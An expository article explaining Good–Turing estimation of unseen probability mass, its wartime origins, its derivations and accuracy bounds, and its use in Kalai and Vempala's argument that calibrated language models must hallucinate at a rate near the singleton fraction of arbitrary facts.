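# Good–Turing missing-mass estimation and the lower bound on language model hallucination

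## Estimating what a sample has missed

Good–Turing estimation is a statistical method for judging how much of a population a sample has missed. A naturalist who has trapped a few thousand moths can use it to estimate the chance that the next moth will belong to a species not yet in the collection, and a linguist can do the same for the next word of a newspaper. The estimate is based on the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample. Alan Turing devised the method during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) applied it to the text from which language models learn, and derived a minimum rate at which a certain class of model must make things up.

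### Items, draws and missing mass

The setting needs only a collection of items (species, words, facts) and a probability distribution, which gives each item a probability so that they all sum to 1. The observer does not know the distribution but has a sample of *n* independent draws from it, meaning that earlier results do not affect later ones. The standard example is drawing a ball from an urn, noting its colour and putting it back before the next draw.

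A sample usually misses some of the items in the urn. The missing mass, *M*, is the total probability of these items, which is the probability that the next draw is an item absent from the sample. *M* depends on the sample as well as the urn, so two people who each draw ten balls from the same urn will generally have different missing masses. *M* is also a strange thing to estimate, because it concerns only the items on which the observer has no data.

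The natural first estimate of an item's probability is its observed frequency, which is *r*/*n* if the item came up *r* times in *n* draws. This works well for common items, but it gives every item outside the sample a probability of zero. The observed frequencies of the items in the sample already sum to 1, which leaves no probability for anything else.

One old fix is to add 1 to every count, including the counts of zero. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, discusses a family of estimates of this type and objects that they require the number of species in the population, which is usually unknown. The estimate can depend heavily on that number. If ten draws produced six different items, adding 1 to every count puts the missing mass at 1/17, or about 6%, when the urn holds seven kinds of item, and at about 98% when it holds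 a thousand.

Turing's estimate needs no such number. It is the singleton fraction, which is the number of items that appear exactly once in the sample (singletons) divided by the number of draws.

Suppose the ten draws come out as A, B, A, C, F, B, D, A, F, E. A appears three times, B and F twice each, and C, D and E once each. Three of the ten draws are singletons, so the estimated missing mass is 3/10. This means the eleventh draw has about a 30% chance of being something new, and the six items already seen share the other 70%. Raw frequencies would have given those six items all of the probability. The denominator is the number of draws, ten. Dividing by the number of distinct items, six, would give one half, which is the fraction of distinct items that appeared only once.

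The rule gives sensible estimates at the extremes: zero if every item in the sample appears at least twice, and 1 if no item repeats. Counting singletons works because an item's chance of appearing exactly once, divided by *n*, nearly equals its expected contribution to the missing mass.

Good worked the estimate out for four real samples, and they cover a wide range.

| Sample in Good's paper | Draws | Distinct items | Singletons | Estimated missing mass |
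|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moths caught in a light trap | 15,609 | 240 | 35 | 0.2% |
| Words of American newspaper English | 43,989 | 6,001 | 2,976 | 7% |
| Nouns in an essay by Macaulay | 8,045 | 2,048 | 990 | 12% |
| Chess openings in a 1951 magazine | 385 | 174 | 126 | 33% |

Good illustrates the newspaper result with a foreigner who learns all 6,001 words in the sample and would still find about one word in fifteen unfamiliar. The chess sample, in which two games share an opening only if their first six moves agree, covers much less. A player who memorised all 174 openings should expect to recognise about two thirds of future games. The chess sample also shows how much raw frequencies can overstate how common rare items are. Each of the 126 openings seen only once has an observed frequency of 1/385, but Good estimates their average true frequency at 0.39/385. Much of the probability left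 for unseen openings comes from correcting this overstatement.

### Turing, Good and the unseen species

The method began as a tool for codebreaking. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, reconstructs the problem from declassified papers. When enciphering a message on the German Naval Enigma machine, an operator picked a group of three letters from a book and disguised it with one of nine tables. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park came to know the nine tables but had to work out which was in use on a given day. Because operators did not pick their letter groups at random, the codebreakers could undo the disguise with each table in turn and see which one yielded groups that operators were known to favour.

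To score the tables, Turing needed a probability for every group. Nearly all of the 26³, or 17,576, possible groups were rare, and the evidence was limited. Raw frequencies would have been misleading, because a single group missing from the records would have given its table a score of zero, however well that table did on every other message.

Good reported for work at Bletchley Park on 27 May 1941 and joined the naval section under Turing. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979), Good dates all of Turing's statistical ideas at Bletchley Park to 1940 or 1941 and recalls being Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941. Turing never published the estimate. Good published it in 1953 with Turing's permission and gave Turing "a very large part of the credit". The paper discusses animals, vocabulary and chess but does not mention codes. Zabell notes that the journal, contrary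 to its usual practice, left out Good's employer, the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Good disclosed the link to Enigma only in 2000.

Naturalists had reached a related problem on their own. In the early 1940s Alexander Steven Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Fisher estimated about 75. Corbet's question asks for a number of species, whereas the missing mass is a probability, and a large number of unseen species can have a small total probability. Shakespeare's vocabulary is an example. Efron and Thisted (1976) counted 31,534 different words in the works, of which 14,376 occur once, and estimated that Shakespeare knew at least another 35,000 or so that never appear. The works run to 884,647 words, so the singleton fraction is only 1.6%. On this estimate, more than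 half of Shakespeare's vocabulary is missing from the works, but only one or two in every hundred words of a newly discovered play would be new. The share of probability, rather than the number of missing words, is the figure that carries over to language models.

### Language models, hallucination and calibration

A language model defines a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes the probability of a text one token at a time, multiplying together the probability of each token given the tokens before it. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers fit this distribution to a very large body of text so that passages like those people write receive high probability.

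The same distribution can be used to predict text and to generate it, but Kalai and Vempala show that one that predicts well can generate falsehoods. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because of the good reviews. A phone keyboard does well to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", along with "salad". People do write sentences like this, so a good predictor must give them some probability. But if the model generates such a sentence from scratch, it will have the right form and almost certainly describe something that didn't happen.

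In this theory, a hallucination is a plausible statement that is false. Gibberish does not count, since it would fool no one. The theory also excludes cases where a model misreports a document the user has supplied, because a program could in principle check the output against the document. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a typical example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in July, June and January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

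Any model that gives every possible string some probability will eventually produce a falsehood, so a theorem is needed only for the rate of hallucination. A model's training text can be treated as one of Good's samples, with each document as a draw and the fact it states as the item drawn. Some facts appear in many documents, some appear in only one, and some that people do write about are missing from the collection. The missing mass is then the probability that the next document written will state a fact absent from the training text, and the singleton fraction estimates it. This idealisation assumes at most one fact per document, no errors in the training text and no dependence between documents. Real collections of text violate all three assumptions. Kalai and Vempala adopt them because, if models must hallucinate even under such favourable conditions, errors in the training data are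 not the only cause.

Getting from missing facts to false statements also requires the idea of calibration. The usual example, due to the statistician Philip Dawid, is a weather forecaster. Forecasters are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for their other forecasts. A forecaster who announces the yearly average every morning is calibrated too, but those forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if the statements it generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in the text people actually write.

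Without a condition of this sort, there could be no lower bound on hallucination, because a model that need not resemble real text can easily avoid falsehood. It can answer "I don't know" to everything, or reproduce its training documents word for word. A model that only reproduces its training documents gives zero probability to every fact outside its sample, which is the same error as estimating probabilities from raw frequencies. A calibrated model has to leave probability for the missing facts. It cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, so it spreads that probability over both, and the false ones are far more numerous.

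That reasoning applies only to what Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from any rule or pattern in the training text. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary, but a model can learn how numbers compare and so infer that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair. The claim is that if a fifth of the training examples of arbitrary facts are singletons, a calibrated model will fabricate about a fifth of the time when it states such facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the same figure as a minimum for birthdays, and contrast them with the capitals of countries, which appear so often in training text that models rarely get them wrong. The claim concerns models just after pretraining. Later training can reduce hallucination, but doing so makes them less calibrated.

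In the theorem, the 20% of birthday facts that "appear exactly once" is a fraction of the training examples, though the wording could also be read as a fraction of the distinct birthday facts in the collection. These fractions can be very different. In Shakespeare's works, words that appear only once make up 46% of the distinct words but 1.6% of the running text.

The model's errors concern facts it never saw, though readers can easily take them to concern the facts it saw once. The singletons only help estimate how many unseen facts there are. Suppose the letters in the ten draws stand for people, and each draw is a document giving that person's birthday. A model could memorise all six birthdays, including those of C, D and E, and never make a mistake about any of them. If it is calibrated, it will still make about three tenths of its birthday statements about people outside the sample,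 and for each of them it has one chance in 365 of naming the right day.

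## Why items seen once measure the unseen

The three tenths in that example came from C, D and E, who are in the sample, but the figure is about people who are not in it. The simplest way to see why this works is to pretend that one of the ten draws hasn't happened yet.

### Removing one draw at a time

In the sample A, B, A, C, F, B, D, A, F, E, the first draw is an A. It would not be new to someone who had seen only the other nine draws, because two of them are also As. The fourth draw would be new, because it is the only C. If we set aside each of the ten draws in turn, three of them, the C, the D and the E, would be new to someone who had seen only the other nine.

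A removed draw is new to the others exactly when its item is a singleton, meaning that it appears only once in the sample. Each of the *n* draws is removed once, so the fraction that would have been new is the number of singletons divided by *n*. This is Turing's estimate.

Statisticians call this leave-one-out estimation and often use it to judge how well a model will do on new data. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) shows that for the missing mass it equals the Good–Turing estimate. Raw frequencies always give an estimate of zero for the missing mass, and removing each draw before testing whether it is new avoids this.

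The procedure is fair because the draws are independent and come from one distribution, so their order carries no information. Documents copied from one another are not independent and break this condition. When it holds, the removed draw is related to the other nine just as a tenth draw is related to the nine before it. The test therefore gives the right answer on average for a sample of *n* − 1 draws, but we want the missing mass after all *n*.

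For some quantities, a single draw can change the value completely, and leave-one-out then fails. Feldman and colleagues give a contrived example of an event that includes every item when the sample has an even number of draws and no item when the number is odd. The event's probability is therefore 1 or 0, and leave-one-out always gives the opposite answer because removing a draw switches even and odd. Leave-one-out works for the missing mass because an extra draw can remove at most one item from the set of unseen items, and that item has little probability on average, as a short calculation shows.

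### Comparing expectations

Consider an item with probability *p*. To appear exactly once in *n* draws, it must come up in one of them and fail to come up in the other *n* − 1. There are *n* choices for the draw in which it appears, so the probability is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all items gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by *n* gives the expected singleton fraction:

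Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The same item is still missing after *m* draws with probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ, and when it is missing it contributes *p* to the missing mass. The expected missing mass after *m* draws is therefore

Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ᵐ

With *m* = *n* − 1 the two sums are identical, so for every distribution, the expected singleton fraction of *n* draws equals the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 draws. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, trace the estimator's form and its various properties to this identity. The counts of different items depend on one another because they must add up to *n*, but the argument still holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even when the terms are dependent.

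Subtracting the expected missing mass after *n* draws leaves the average error, or bias, of the estimate:

Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ − Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ = Σ *p*²(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

No term on the right is negative, so the estimate is on average slightly too high. Each term is the probability that the last draw is a given item seen for the first time, *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, multiplied by *p*, the amount by which the missing mass then falls. The bias is therefore the average amount by which the last draw reduces the missing mass, a reduction that leave-one-out does not account for.

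Since *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ is a probability, it is at most 1, so *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ is at most 1/*n*. The bias is an average of these quantities in which each item has weight *p*, so it lies between 0 and 1/*n*. With a million draws, the estimate is too high by at most one millionth on average, although the estimate from a single sample can be much further off in either direction.

Maximizing *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ over *p* gives a tighter limit. The expression is largest when *p* = 1/*n*, where it is about 0.37/*n* for large samples. The worst case is therefore an urn in which every item has probability 1/*n*.

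### One hundred equally likely items

Drawing 100 times from an urn of 100 equally likely items is this worst case. A given item is never drawn with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. About 37 items will be missing, and since each has probability 1/100, the expected missing mass is also 0.366.

The chance that a given item appears exactly once is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or 0.370. The sample should therefore contain about 37 singletons, so the expected singleton fraction over 100 draws is 0.370. This fraction overestimates the missing mass by 0.0037 on average, and no distribution gives a larger bias at this sample size.

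The number of singletons nearly matches the number of missing items only because of this sample size. After 200 draws from the same urn, the expected counts are about 13 missing items and 27 singletons. The singleton fraction, 27 out of 200 or 0.135, is still close to the expected missing mass of 0.134.

### Why the number of items drops out

The singleton fraction can be computed without knowing that the urn holds 100 items. Its expected value is close to the expected missing mass because each item adds nearly the same amount to both. In a sample of 100 draws, an item with probability 0.1 is almost sure to appear many times, so it adds only about 0.000003 to each. An item with probability one in a million adds almost exactly one in a million to each. The two totals therefore stay close for any mixture of common and rare items, in any numbers.

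Suppose that in a second urn, one item has probability 0.63 and a million others share the remaining 0.37 equally. A sample of 100 draws will typically contain the common item about 63 times and about 37 rare items once each. The singleton fraction and the missing mass are both about 0.37, as they were for the urn of 100 equal items, but the number of missing items is more than 999,900 instead of about 37.

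The distribution does affect the small bias, though even there its influence is limited. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, note that statisticians often simplify the problem by treating the sample size as random, following what they call a Poisson model. The counts of different items then become independent and the bias disappears. With a fixed sample size the bias is real, and Lee and Böhme work out what it depends on. They write the expected missing mass as an alternating series in the expected values of *N*₁, *N*₂, *N*₃ and so on, where *N*ᵣ is the number of items that appear exactly *r* times:

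*N*₁/*n* − *N*₂/(number of pairs of draws) + *N*₃/(number of triples of draws) − …

The leading term is the Good–Turing estimate. In the ten-draw sample, two items appear twice and one appears three times. Ten draws contain 45 pairs and 120 triples, so the series gives 3/10 − 2/45 + 1/120, or about 0.264.

The series leaves a remainder of Σ *p*ⁿ⁺¹, the only part that the expected counts do not determine. For 100 equally likely items and 100 draws, it is 10⁻²⁰⁰. The paper's title refers to this result, that on average the counts of observed items determine the probability of unseen ones with almost no need to know the distribution. Lee and Böhme do not recommend the full series as a practical estimator because it varies too much from one sample to the next.

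### Good's general formula

Good reached the estimate by asking the more general question of how much probability to give an item that has appeared *r* times. If an item is chosen from a population of *s* items, each with equal chance, and it appears *r* times in the sample, Bayes's theorem gives the probability that it is any particular one of the *s*.

Before the count, each item has probability 1/*s* of being the chosen one. An item of probability *p* appears exactly *r* times with a probability proportional to *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʳ. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives each item its weight after the count, and the average probability of an item that has appeared *r* times is

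Σ *p*ʳ⁺¹(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʳ ÷ Σ *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʳ

The factor 1/*s* has cancelled. Apart from a known multiplier, the sum on the right is the expected number of items that appear *r* times in *n* draws. The sum on the left is, again apart from a known multiplier, the expected number that appear *r* + 1 times in *n* + 1 draws. With the multipliers in place, the average probability equals

(*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1) × (expected *N*ᵣ₊₁ in *n* + 1 draws) ÷ (expected *N*ᵣ in *n* draws)

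So far everything is exact. The unknown probabilities now matter only through two expected counts, and the sample supplies an observed value for each. Using the observed counts, and ignoring the difference between *n* and *n* + 1, gives (*r* + 1)*N*ᵣ₊₁/(*nN*ᵣ) for one item. There are *N*ᵣ such items, so their total probability is approximately

(*r* + 1)*N*ᵣ₊₁/*n*

Setting *r* to 0 gives *N*₁/*n*, the singleton fraction. The estimate for a single missing item has *N*₀, the unknown number of missing items, in its denominator, but multiplying by *N*₀ to get the total for all missing items cancels it. Statisticians call this reasoning empirical Bayes because the data provide what a Bayesian would normally assume in advance about how probability is spread over the items.

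Leave-one-out gives the same formula. A removed draw matches *r* of the remaining draws exactly when its item appears *r* + 1 times in the full sample. Each such item accounts for *r* + 1 of the removals.

For the urn of 100 equal items and 100 draws, the formula performs as follows on average.

| Times seen | Expected number of items | True total probability | Total from raw frequencies | Total from Good's formula |
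|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6 | 0.366 | 0 | 0.370 |
| 1 | 37.0 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 0.185 | 0.370 | 0.183 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 0.061 | 0.183 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.014 |

Raw frequencies are double the true probability for items seen twice, and four times the true probability for items seen four times. These items appeared more often only by chance. Good's formula gives every item close to 1/100, however often it appeared, because it uses the whole pattern of counts. Good criticized the older rules that add a constant to each count because they need *s* and because they estimate each item's probability from its own count alone.

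The formula also does well on real language. *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears* (Gale and Sampson, 1995) describes a test on 44 million words of news reports, with the pairs of adjacent words split at random into two halves. About two million different pairs appeared once in the first half, and 449,721 appeared twice. The formula predicts from these counts that a pair seen once in the first half will appear 0.446 times, on average, in the second. The actual average was 0.448.

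### Noise at high counts

That test had enormous counts, but in smaller samples the general formula soon becomes erratic. Applied to the ten draws, it gives C, D and E a total probability of 0.4, B and F a total of 0.3, and A, the most common item in the sample, zero. The formula always gives zero to the item with the highest count, because no item appears exactly one more time than that.

Good's sample of nouns from Macaulay has the same problem at higher counts. It contains 34 nouns that appear nine times, 17 that appear ten times and 24 that appear eleven times. These figures should decline steadily, and the rise from 17 to 24 is an accident of sampling. But the formula uses the ratio of neighbouring figures, so it treats a noun seen nine times as if it had appeared 5 times, and one seen ten times as if it had appeared 15.5 times. Gale and Sampson found an even worse case in a sample of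 30,902 speech patterns. No pattern occurred exactly eleven times, so the formula gives zero probability to every pattern that occurred ten times.

The remedy is to smooth the counts before using them, replacing the irregular series *N*₁, *N*₂, *N*₃, … with a smooth one that estimates the expected values. Good suggested several methods, including drawing a curve by eye through the square roots of the counts. To limit the smoothing, he imagined the counts as piles of pennies, with *N*ᵣ pennies in the *r*th pile. Smoothing moves pennies between piles, and a penny that ends up in the *r*th pile should seldom have moved much further than √*r* places. One of the smoothed curves changes the 5 and 15.5 for Macaulay's nouns to 8.2 and 9.2.

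Smoothing requires some assumptions about the distribution, which the method was supposed to avoid, but Good argued that these need only be local, such as that the curve bends gently over any nine neighbouring counts. Gale and Sampson's simpler version assumes more, because it fits a straight line to the counts on logarithmic scales. It first spreads isolated high counts over the gaps around them, and at the low end it keeps the raw counts for as long as they give a significantly different answer than the line does. A straight line suits language, where Gale and Sampson found one in about a dozen data sets, but it may not suit other material. On 20 artificial texts of 100,000 words each, their estimates were typically within about 15% of the true probabilities, while adding one half to every count typically gave estimates that were wrong by a factor of three.

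These difficulties largely don't affect the missing-mass estimate. It depends only on *N*₁, which in data with many rare items is the largest count and so varies least relative to its size. By Good's approximation, a count typically differs from its expected value by no more than about its square root, which is about 3% for Macaulay's 990 singletons but about a quarter for the 17 nouns that appear ten times. Kalai and Vempala's bound uses only the singleton count, so it requires no smoothing.

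### A total probability, not a number of items

The number of missing items cancels out of the derivation, so the estimate contains no information about it. Many missing items can have a small total probability, as Shakespeare's unused words do. In *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation*, Bastos and Montalvão (2025) simulated 1,000 draws from a very uneven distribution over 1,000 symbols. The sample missed 859 symbols, but their total probability was only 0.0467.

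Estimating the number of unseen items requires an assumption about how probability is spread among items too rare to have appeared. For chess openings, Good assumed a particular family of distributions, fitted it to the 174 openings in the sample, and estimated a total of 1,132. He added that the sample was too small for this estimate to be reliable. His estimate of the missing mass did not require assuming a family of distributions.

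The estimate also doesn't show how the missing mass divides among the missing items. Gale and Sampson used a grammatical scheme that allows 1,944 types of noun phrase, but only 74 occurred in their sample of 34,204 phrases. Twelve types occurred exactly once, so the 1,870 missing types have an estimated total probability of 0.00035. Dividing this equally would give each type about one chance in five million. But the types are combinations of features such as number and grammatical role, and Gale and Sampson could estimate how common each feature was. They used these estimates to calculate that one ordinary missing type was about 5,000 times as probable as a type that covers exclamations like "These dead!". They could do this only because the missing types were built from parts that occurred in the sample. The sample provides no comparable evidence for an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's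 birthday.

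## How accurate the estimate is for a single sample

The bias, at most 1/*n*, is the average error over many samples, but anyone who uses the estimate has only one. For 100 draws from the urn of 100 equally likely items, the bias is 0.0037, but the singleton fraction and the missing mass typically differ by about 0.08 in a single sample, roughly twenty times as much. The developer of a language model also has only one training collection, drawn from an unknown distribution of facts. A theorem about such a model therefore needs a bound on the error that holds for nearly every sample and for every distribution.

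McAllester and Schapire (2000), in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, observed that language researchers had used the estimate extensively but that, to their knowledge, no one had formally analysed how fast it approaches the true value. Their analysis and the sharper ones that followed rely on concentration, the tendency of a quantity computed from many independent draws to stay close to its expected value. The singleton fraction and the missing mass both concentrate, and their expected values lie within 1/*n* of each other, so the two are usually close.

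### The singleton fraction

In the sample A, B, A, C, F, B, D, A, F, E, replacing the C with another D removes two singletons, because C disappears and D now appears twice. Replacing the second B with a G adds two, because B and G now appear once each. A single replacement changes the counts of at most two items, so it can't add or remove more than two singletons. Changing one draw therefore changes the singleton fraction by at most 2/*n*.

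McDiarmid's inequality turns this limit into a statement about probability. Suppose that replacing any one draw, whatever the other draws are, changes a quantity by at most *c*. Then the probability that the quantity exceeds its expected value by more than *c*√(*n* ln(1/δ)/2) is at most δ, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the same limit applies below the expected value. The square root appears because independent draws mostly cancel one another's effects. With *c* = 2/*n*, the margin for the singleton fraction is

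√(2 ln(1/δ)/*n*)

For 10,000 draws and δ = 1%, this comes to 0.030.

### Why the missing mass is harder

The same argument fails for the missing mass because a single draw can change it by a large amount. Suppose one item has probability 1/2. A sample of 10,000 draws could contain that item only once, and replacing that draw would then raise the missing mass by about 1/2. Such a sample has a probability of around 10⁻³⁰⁰⁶, but McDiarmid's condition must hold for every possible sample. With *c* = 1/2, the margin is about 76, which is useless for a quantity that can't exceed 1.

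McAllester and Schapire avoided this problem by setting aside the most common items. For 10,000 draws at 99% confidence, the threshold in their proof is a probability of about 0.003, and a sample almost certainly contains every item above it. Replacing one draw changes the missing mass among the remaining items by at most twice the threshold, so McDiarmid's inequality applies again. However, the threshold contains a factor of ln *n*, which makes the margin large. At 99% confidence, the margin is 0.135 for a million draws and 1.04 for 10,000, which is uninformative because the missing mass cannot exceed 1.

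They removed the factor in one direction, showing that the missing mass rarely exceeds the singleton fraction by more than a fixed multiple of √(ln(3/δ)/*n*). They left open whether a similar limit holds on how far the missing mass falls below the singleton fraction, which is the direction that a lower bound on hallucination requires.

### Treating the missing items as independent

*Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error* (McAllester and Ortiz, 2003) supplied the missing direction. The missing mass is a sum with one term per item, equal to the item's probability if the item is absent from the sample and zero if it is present. These terms are negatively associated, because draws that miss one item must land on others, so the absence of one item makes the absence of another less likely. This makes large deviations less likely, since an unexpected absence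 tends to be offset by the presence of other items.

The proof uses this through Chernoff's method. Let *D* be the amount by which the missing mass exceeds its expected value, and let λ be a positive number. A positive quantity reaches *K* times its average with probability at most 1/*K*, so the probability that *D* is at least ε is at most the average of *e*^(λ*D*) divided by *e*^(λε). If the terms were independent, the average of *e*^(λ*D*) would be a product with one factor for each item. Under negative association, the average is at most that product, so a bound that the method gives for independent terms also holds for the actual terms.

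The remaining task is to bound each factor, which is difficult because the terms vary widely in size and probability. McAllester and Ortiz list five standard inequalities that can't handle such a mixture. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, uses only the range of each term. It makes the same allowance for an item of probability 1/2 after ten draws as after ten million, when the item is virtually certain to have appeared. The resulting bound does not improve as the sample grows.

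An inequality that Kearns and Saul published in 1998, in work on neural networks, also takes account of how likely each value is. If an item has probability *p*, it is missing with probability *q* = (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the inequality limits its factor to

exp(λ²*p*²(1 − 2*q*) / (4 ln((1 − *q*)/*q*)))

When *q* is tiny, the logarithm is at least about *np*, so the exponent is at most about λ²*p*/(4*n*). *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2012) proves that the exponent is at most λ²*p*/(4*n*) for every item. For an item of probability 1/2 and 100 draws, the exponent is 0.0009λ², compared with 0.031λ² from Hoeffding's inequality.

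Multiplying the factors adds their exponents. Since the probabilities of all items sum to 1, the total exponent is at most λ²/(4*n*), which again does not depend on the number of items. The probability that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by ε is therefore at most exp(λ²/(4*n*) − λε). Setting λ to 2*n*ε minimizes this bound and gives the first of the two bounds below. A similar argument gives the second.

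P(*M* is above its expected value by ε or more) ≤ exp(−*n*ε²)

P(*M* is below its expected value by ε or more) ≤ exp(−1.92*n*ε²)

McAllester and Ortiz had already proved the first, and the second with a constant of about 1.36 instead of 1.92. Their proofs were longer and used an approach that Berend and Kontorovich describe as thermodynamic. Some of their results also relied on the Kearns–Saul inequality, for which the original paper only sketched a proof. Berend and Kontorovich could not complete the sketch and found no proof elsewhere, so they wrote a different one. They take the logarithm of both sides and study the difference as a function of the probability in the inequality. The second derivative of this difference is a square, so the difference is convex. At probability 1/2 both it and its slope are zero, so it is never negative.

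In *Novel Deviation Bounds for Mixture of Independent Bernoulli Variables*, Yari Saeed Khanloo (2014) later derived bounds that account for variance and are sharper for small deviations in large samples. The paper also argues that standard inequalities can be made to work for the missing mass but may give weak results.

### The combined guarantee

Kalai and Vempala put the two halves together. They allow a total failure probability of δ and divide it equally among the four things that can go wrong, namely that the singleton fraction or the missing mass is too high or too low. With probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass is then within √(ln(4/δ)/*n*) of its expected value and the singleton fraction within √(2 ln(4/δ)/*n*) of its own. Adding the 1/*n* between the expected values, and rounding up, gives

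|*M* − singleton fraction| ≤ 3√(ln(4/δ)/*n*)

The table shows this margin at 99% confidence, between McAllester and Schapire's original two-sided bound and a one-sided version.

| Draws | Bound from 2000, either direction | Current bound, either direction | Amount by which *M* can fall below the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.04 | 0.073 | 0.056 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.135 | 0.0073 | 0.0056 |
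| 100,000,000 | 0.017 | 0.00073 | 0.00056 |

If one fifth of a million independent draws are singletons, the missing mass is between 0.193 and 0.207 with 99% confidence. Cutting the margin of error to a tenth of its size takes a hundred times as many draws. For the same number of draws, lowering the failure probability from one in a hundred to one in a million widens the margin by only about 60%.

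The last column is the relevant one for hallucination. Kalai and Vempala want to prove that a calibrated model fabricates *at least* so often, so the error that could make their claim false is a singleton fraction that overstates the missing mass. An estimate that is too low would leave the claim true, only weaker than it needed to be. Only two things can now go wrong, a singleton fraction that is too high and a missing mass that is too low, so each can have half of δ. For any δ up to 1/3, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ

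*M* ≥ singleton fraction − √(6 ln(2/δ)/*n*)

About two thirds of this margin comes from chance variation in the number of singletons. Berend and Kontorovich's sharper constant affects the remaining third, so it narrows the whole margin by only about 6%. The estimate is also biased upward, which is the harmful direction, but this bias is negligible next to the margin.

### The typical error

Because the guarantee has to cover the worst distribution, and the proof adds slack of its own, it overstates the error that most users will meet. A better guide to that is the mean squared error, the average over samples of the squared difference between the estimate and the missing mass. Its square root, which serves here as the typical error, is on the same scale as the missing mass itself. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, expresses it through the expected values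 of *N*₁ and *N*₂, the numbers of items seen once and twice. Apart from terms of order 1/*n*², the mean squared error is

[(*N*₁/*n*)(1 − *N*₁/*n*) + 2*N*₂/*n*] / *n*

The formula is easiest to understand in the Poisson model, where the sample size is random and the counts of different items are independent. An item seen once adds 1/*n* to the estimate only, an absent item of probability *p* adds *p* to the missing mass only, and an item seen twice or more adds to neither. Each item's error averages to zero, so the mean squared error is the sum of the items' average squared errors. Items seen once contribute *N*₁/*n*². Absent items contribute the expected sum of their squared probabilities, which equals 2*N*₂/*n*² by the same relation between neighbouring counts that underlies Good's formula. Fixing the sample size subtracts (*N*₁/*n*)²/*n* from this total.

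To find the worst case, suppose that every item has probability *c*/*n*, so that each appears *c* times on average. The formula becomes

[(1 + *c*)*e*⁻ᶜ − *e*⁻²ᶜ] / *n*

The mean squared error is largest when *ce*ᶜ = 2, which puts *c* at about 0.853 and the error at 0.608/*n*. Among urns of equally likely items, the worst therefore holds about 1.17 items per draw. Skorski proves that no other distribution gives a larger error, apart from the 1/*n*² terms. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman and colleagues, 2017) had already shown that the worst-case error lies between 0.6080/*n* and 0.6179/*n*.

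The typical error is therefore at most about 0.78/√*n*, or 0.00078 for a million draws. The limit is lower if the urn holds few kinds of item compared with the number of draws. For 10,000 draws and at most 1,000 kinds of item, Skorski's result gives a worst case of about 0.083/*n*, which occurs when one item has about 84% of the probability and the others share the rest equally.

Applying the formula to the four samples in Good's paper shows how conservative the guarantee is. The values in the last column below are calculated with the observed counts in place of the expected ones, assuming that every item seen more than once appeared exactly twice. This assumption makes the error as large as the data allow.

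| Sample | Estimated missing mass | Guaranteed margin at 99% | Typical error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moths | 0.2% | 5.9 points | 0.1 points |
| Newspaper words | 7% | 3.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Macaulay's nouns | 12% | 8.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Chess openings | 33% | 37 points | 3.5 points |

For the 385 chess games, the guarantee allows any missing mass from zero to about 70%, while the typical error given by the formula is 3.5 percentage points or less. Both columns assume independent draws, but the words of an essay are not independent. The moth estimate is very accurate in absolute terms, but an error of 0.1 percentage points could still be more than half of the estimate. The size of such relative errors depends on how probability is distributed among the rarest items.

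The longer proofs help mainly when the allowed failure probability is very small. By Chebyshev's inequality, an error at least ten times the root-mean-square error has a probability of at most 1%, so the mean squared error bound of 0.608/*n* alone gives a 99% margin of 7.8/√*n*. The combined guarantee gives 7.3/√*n*, which is only slightly better. But for a failure probability of one in a million, Chebyshev's inequality gives 780/√*n* and the combined guarantee gives 11.7/√*n*.

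### A more general proof, and where it stops

Feldman and colleagues obtain the 1/*n* rate again as a special case of a result on leave-one-out estimation. Their setting is any event that depends on the sample, of which "the next draw is an unseen item" is one example. They measure the event's stability by γ, the average probability of the outcomes that enter or leave the event when one draw is deleted, and prove that the mean squared error of leave-one-out is at most

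1/(2*n*) + 3γ

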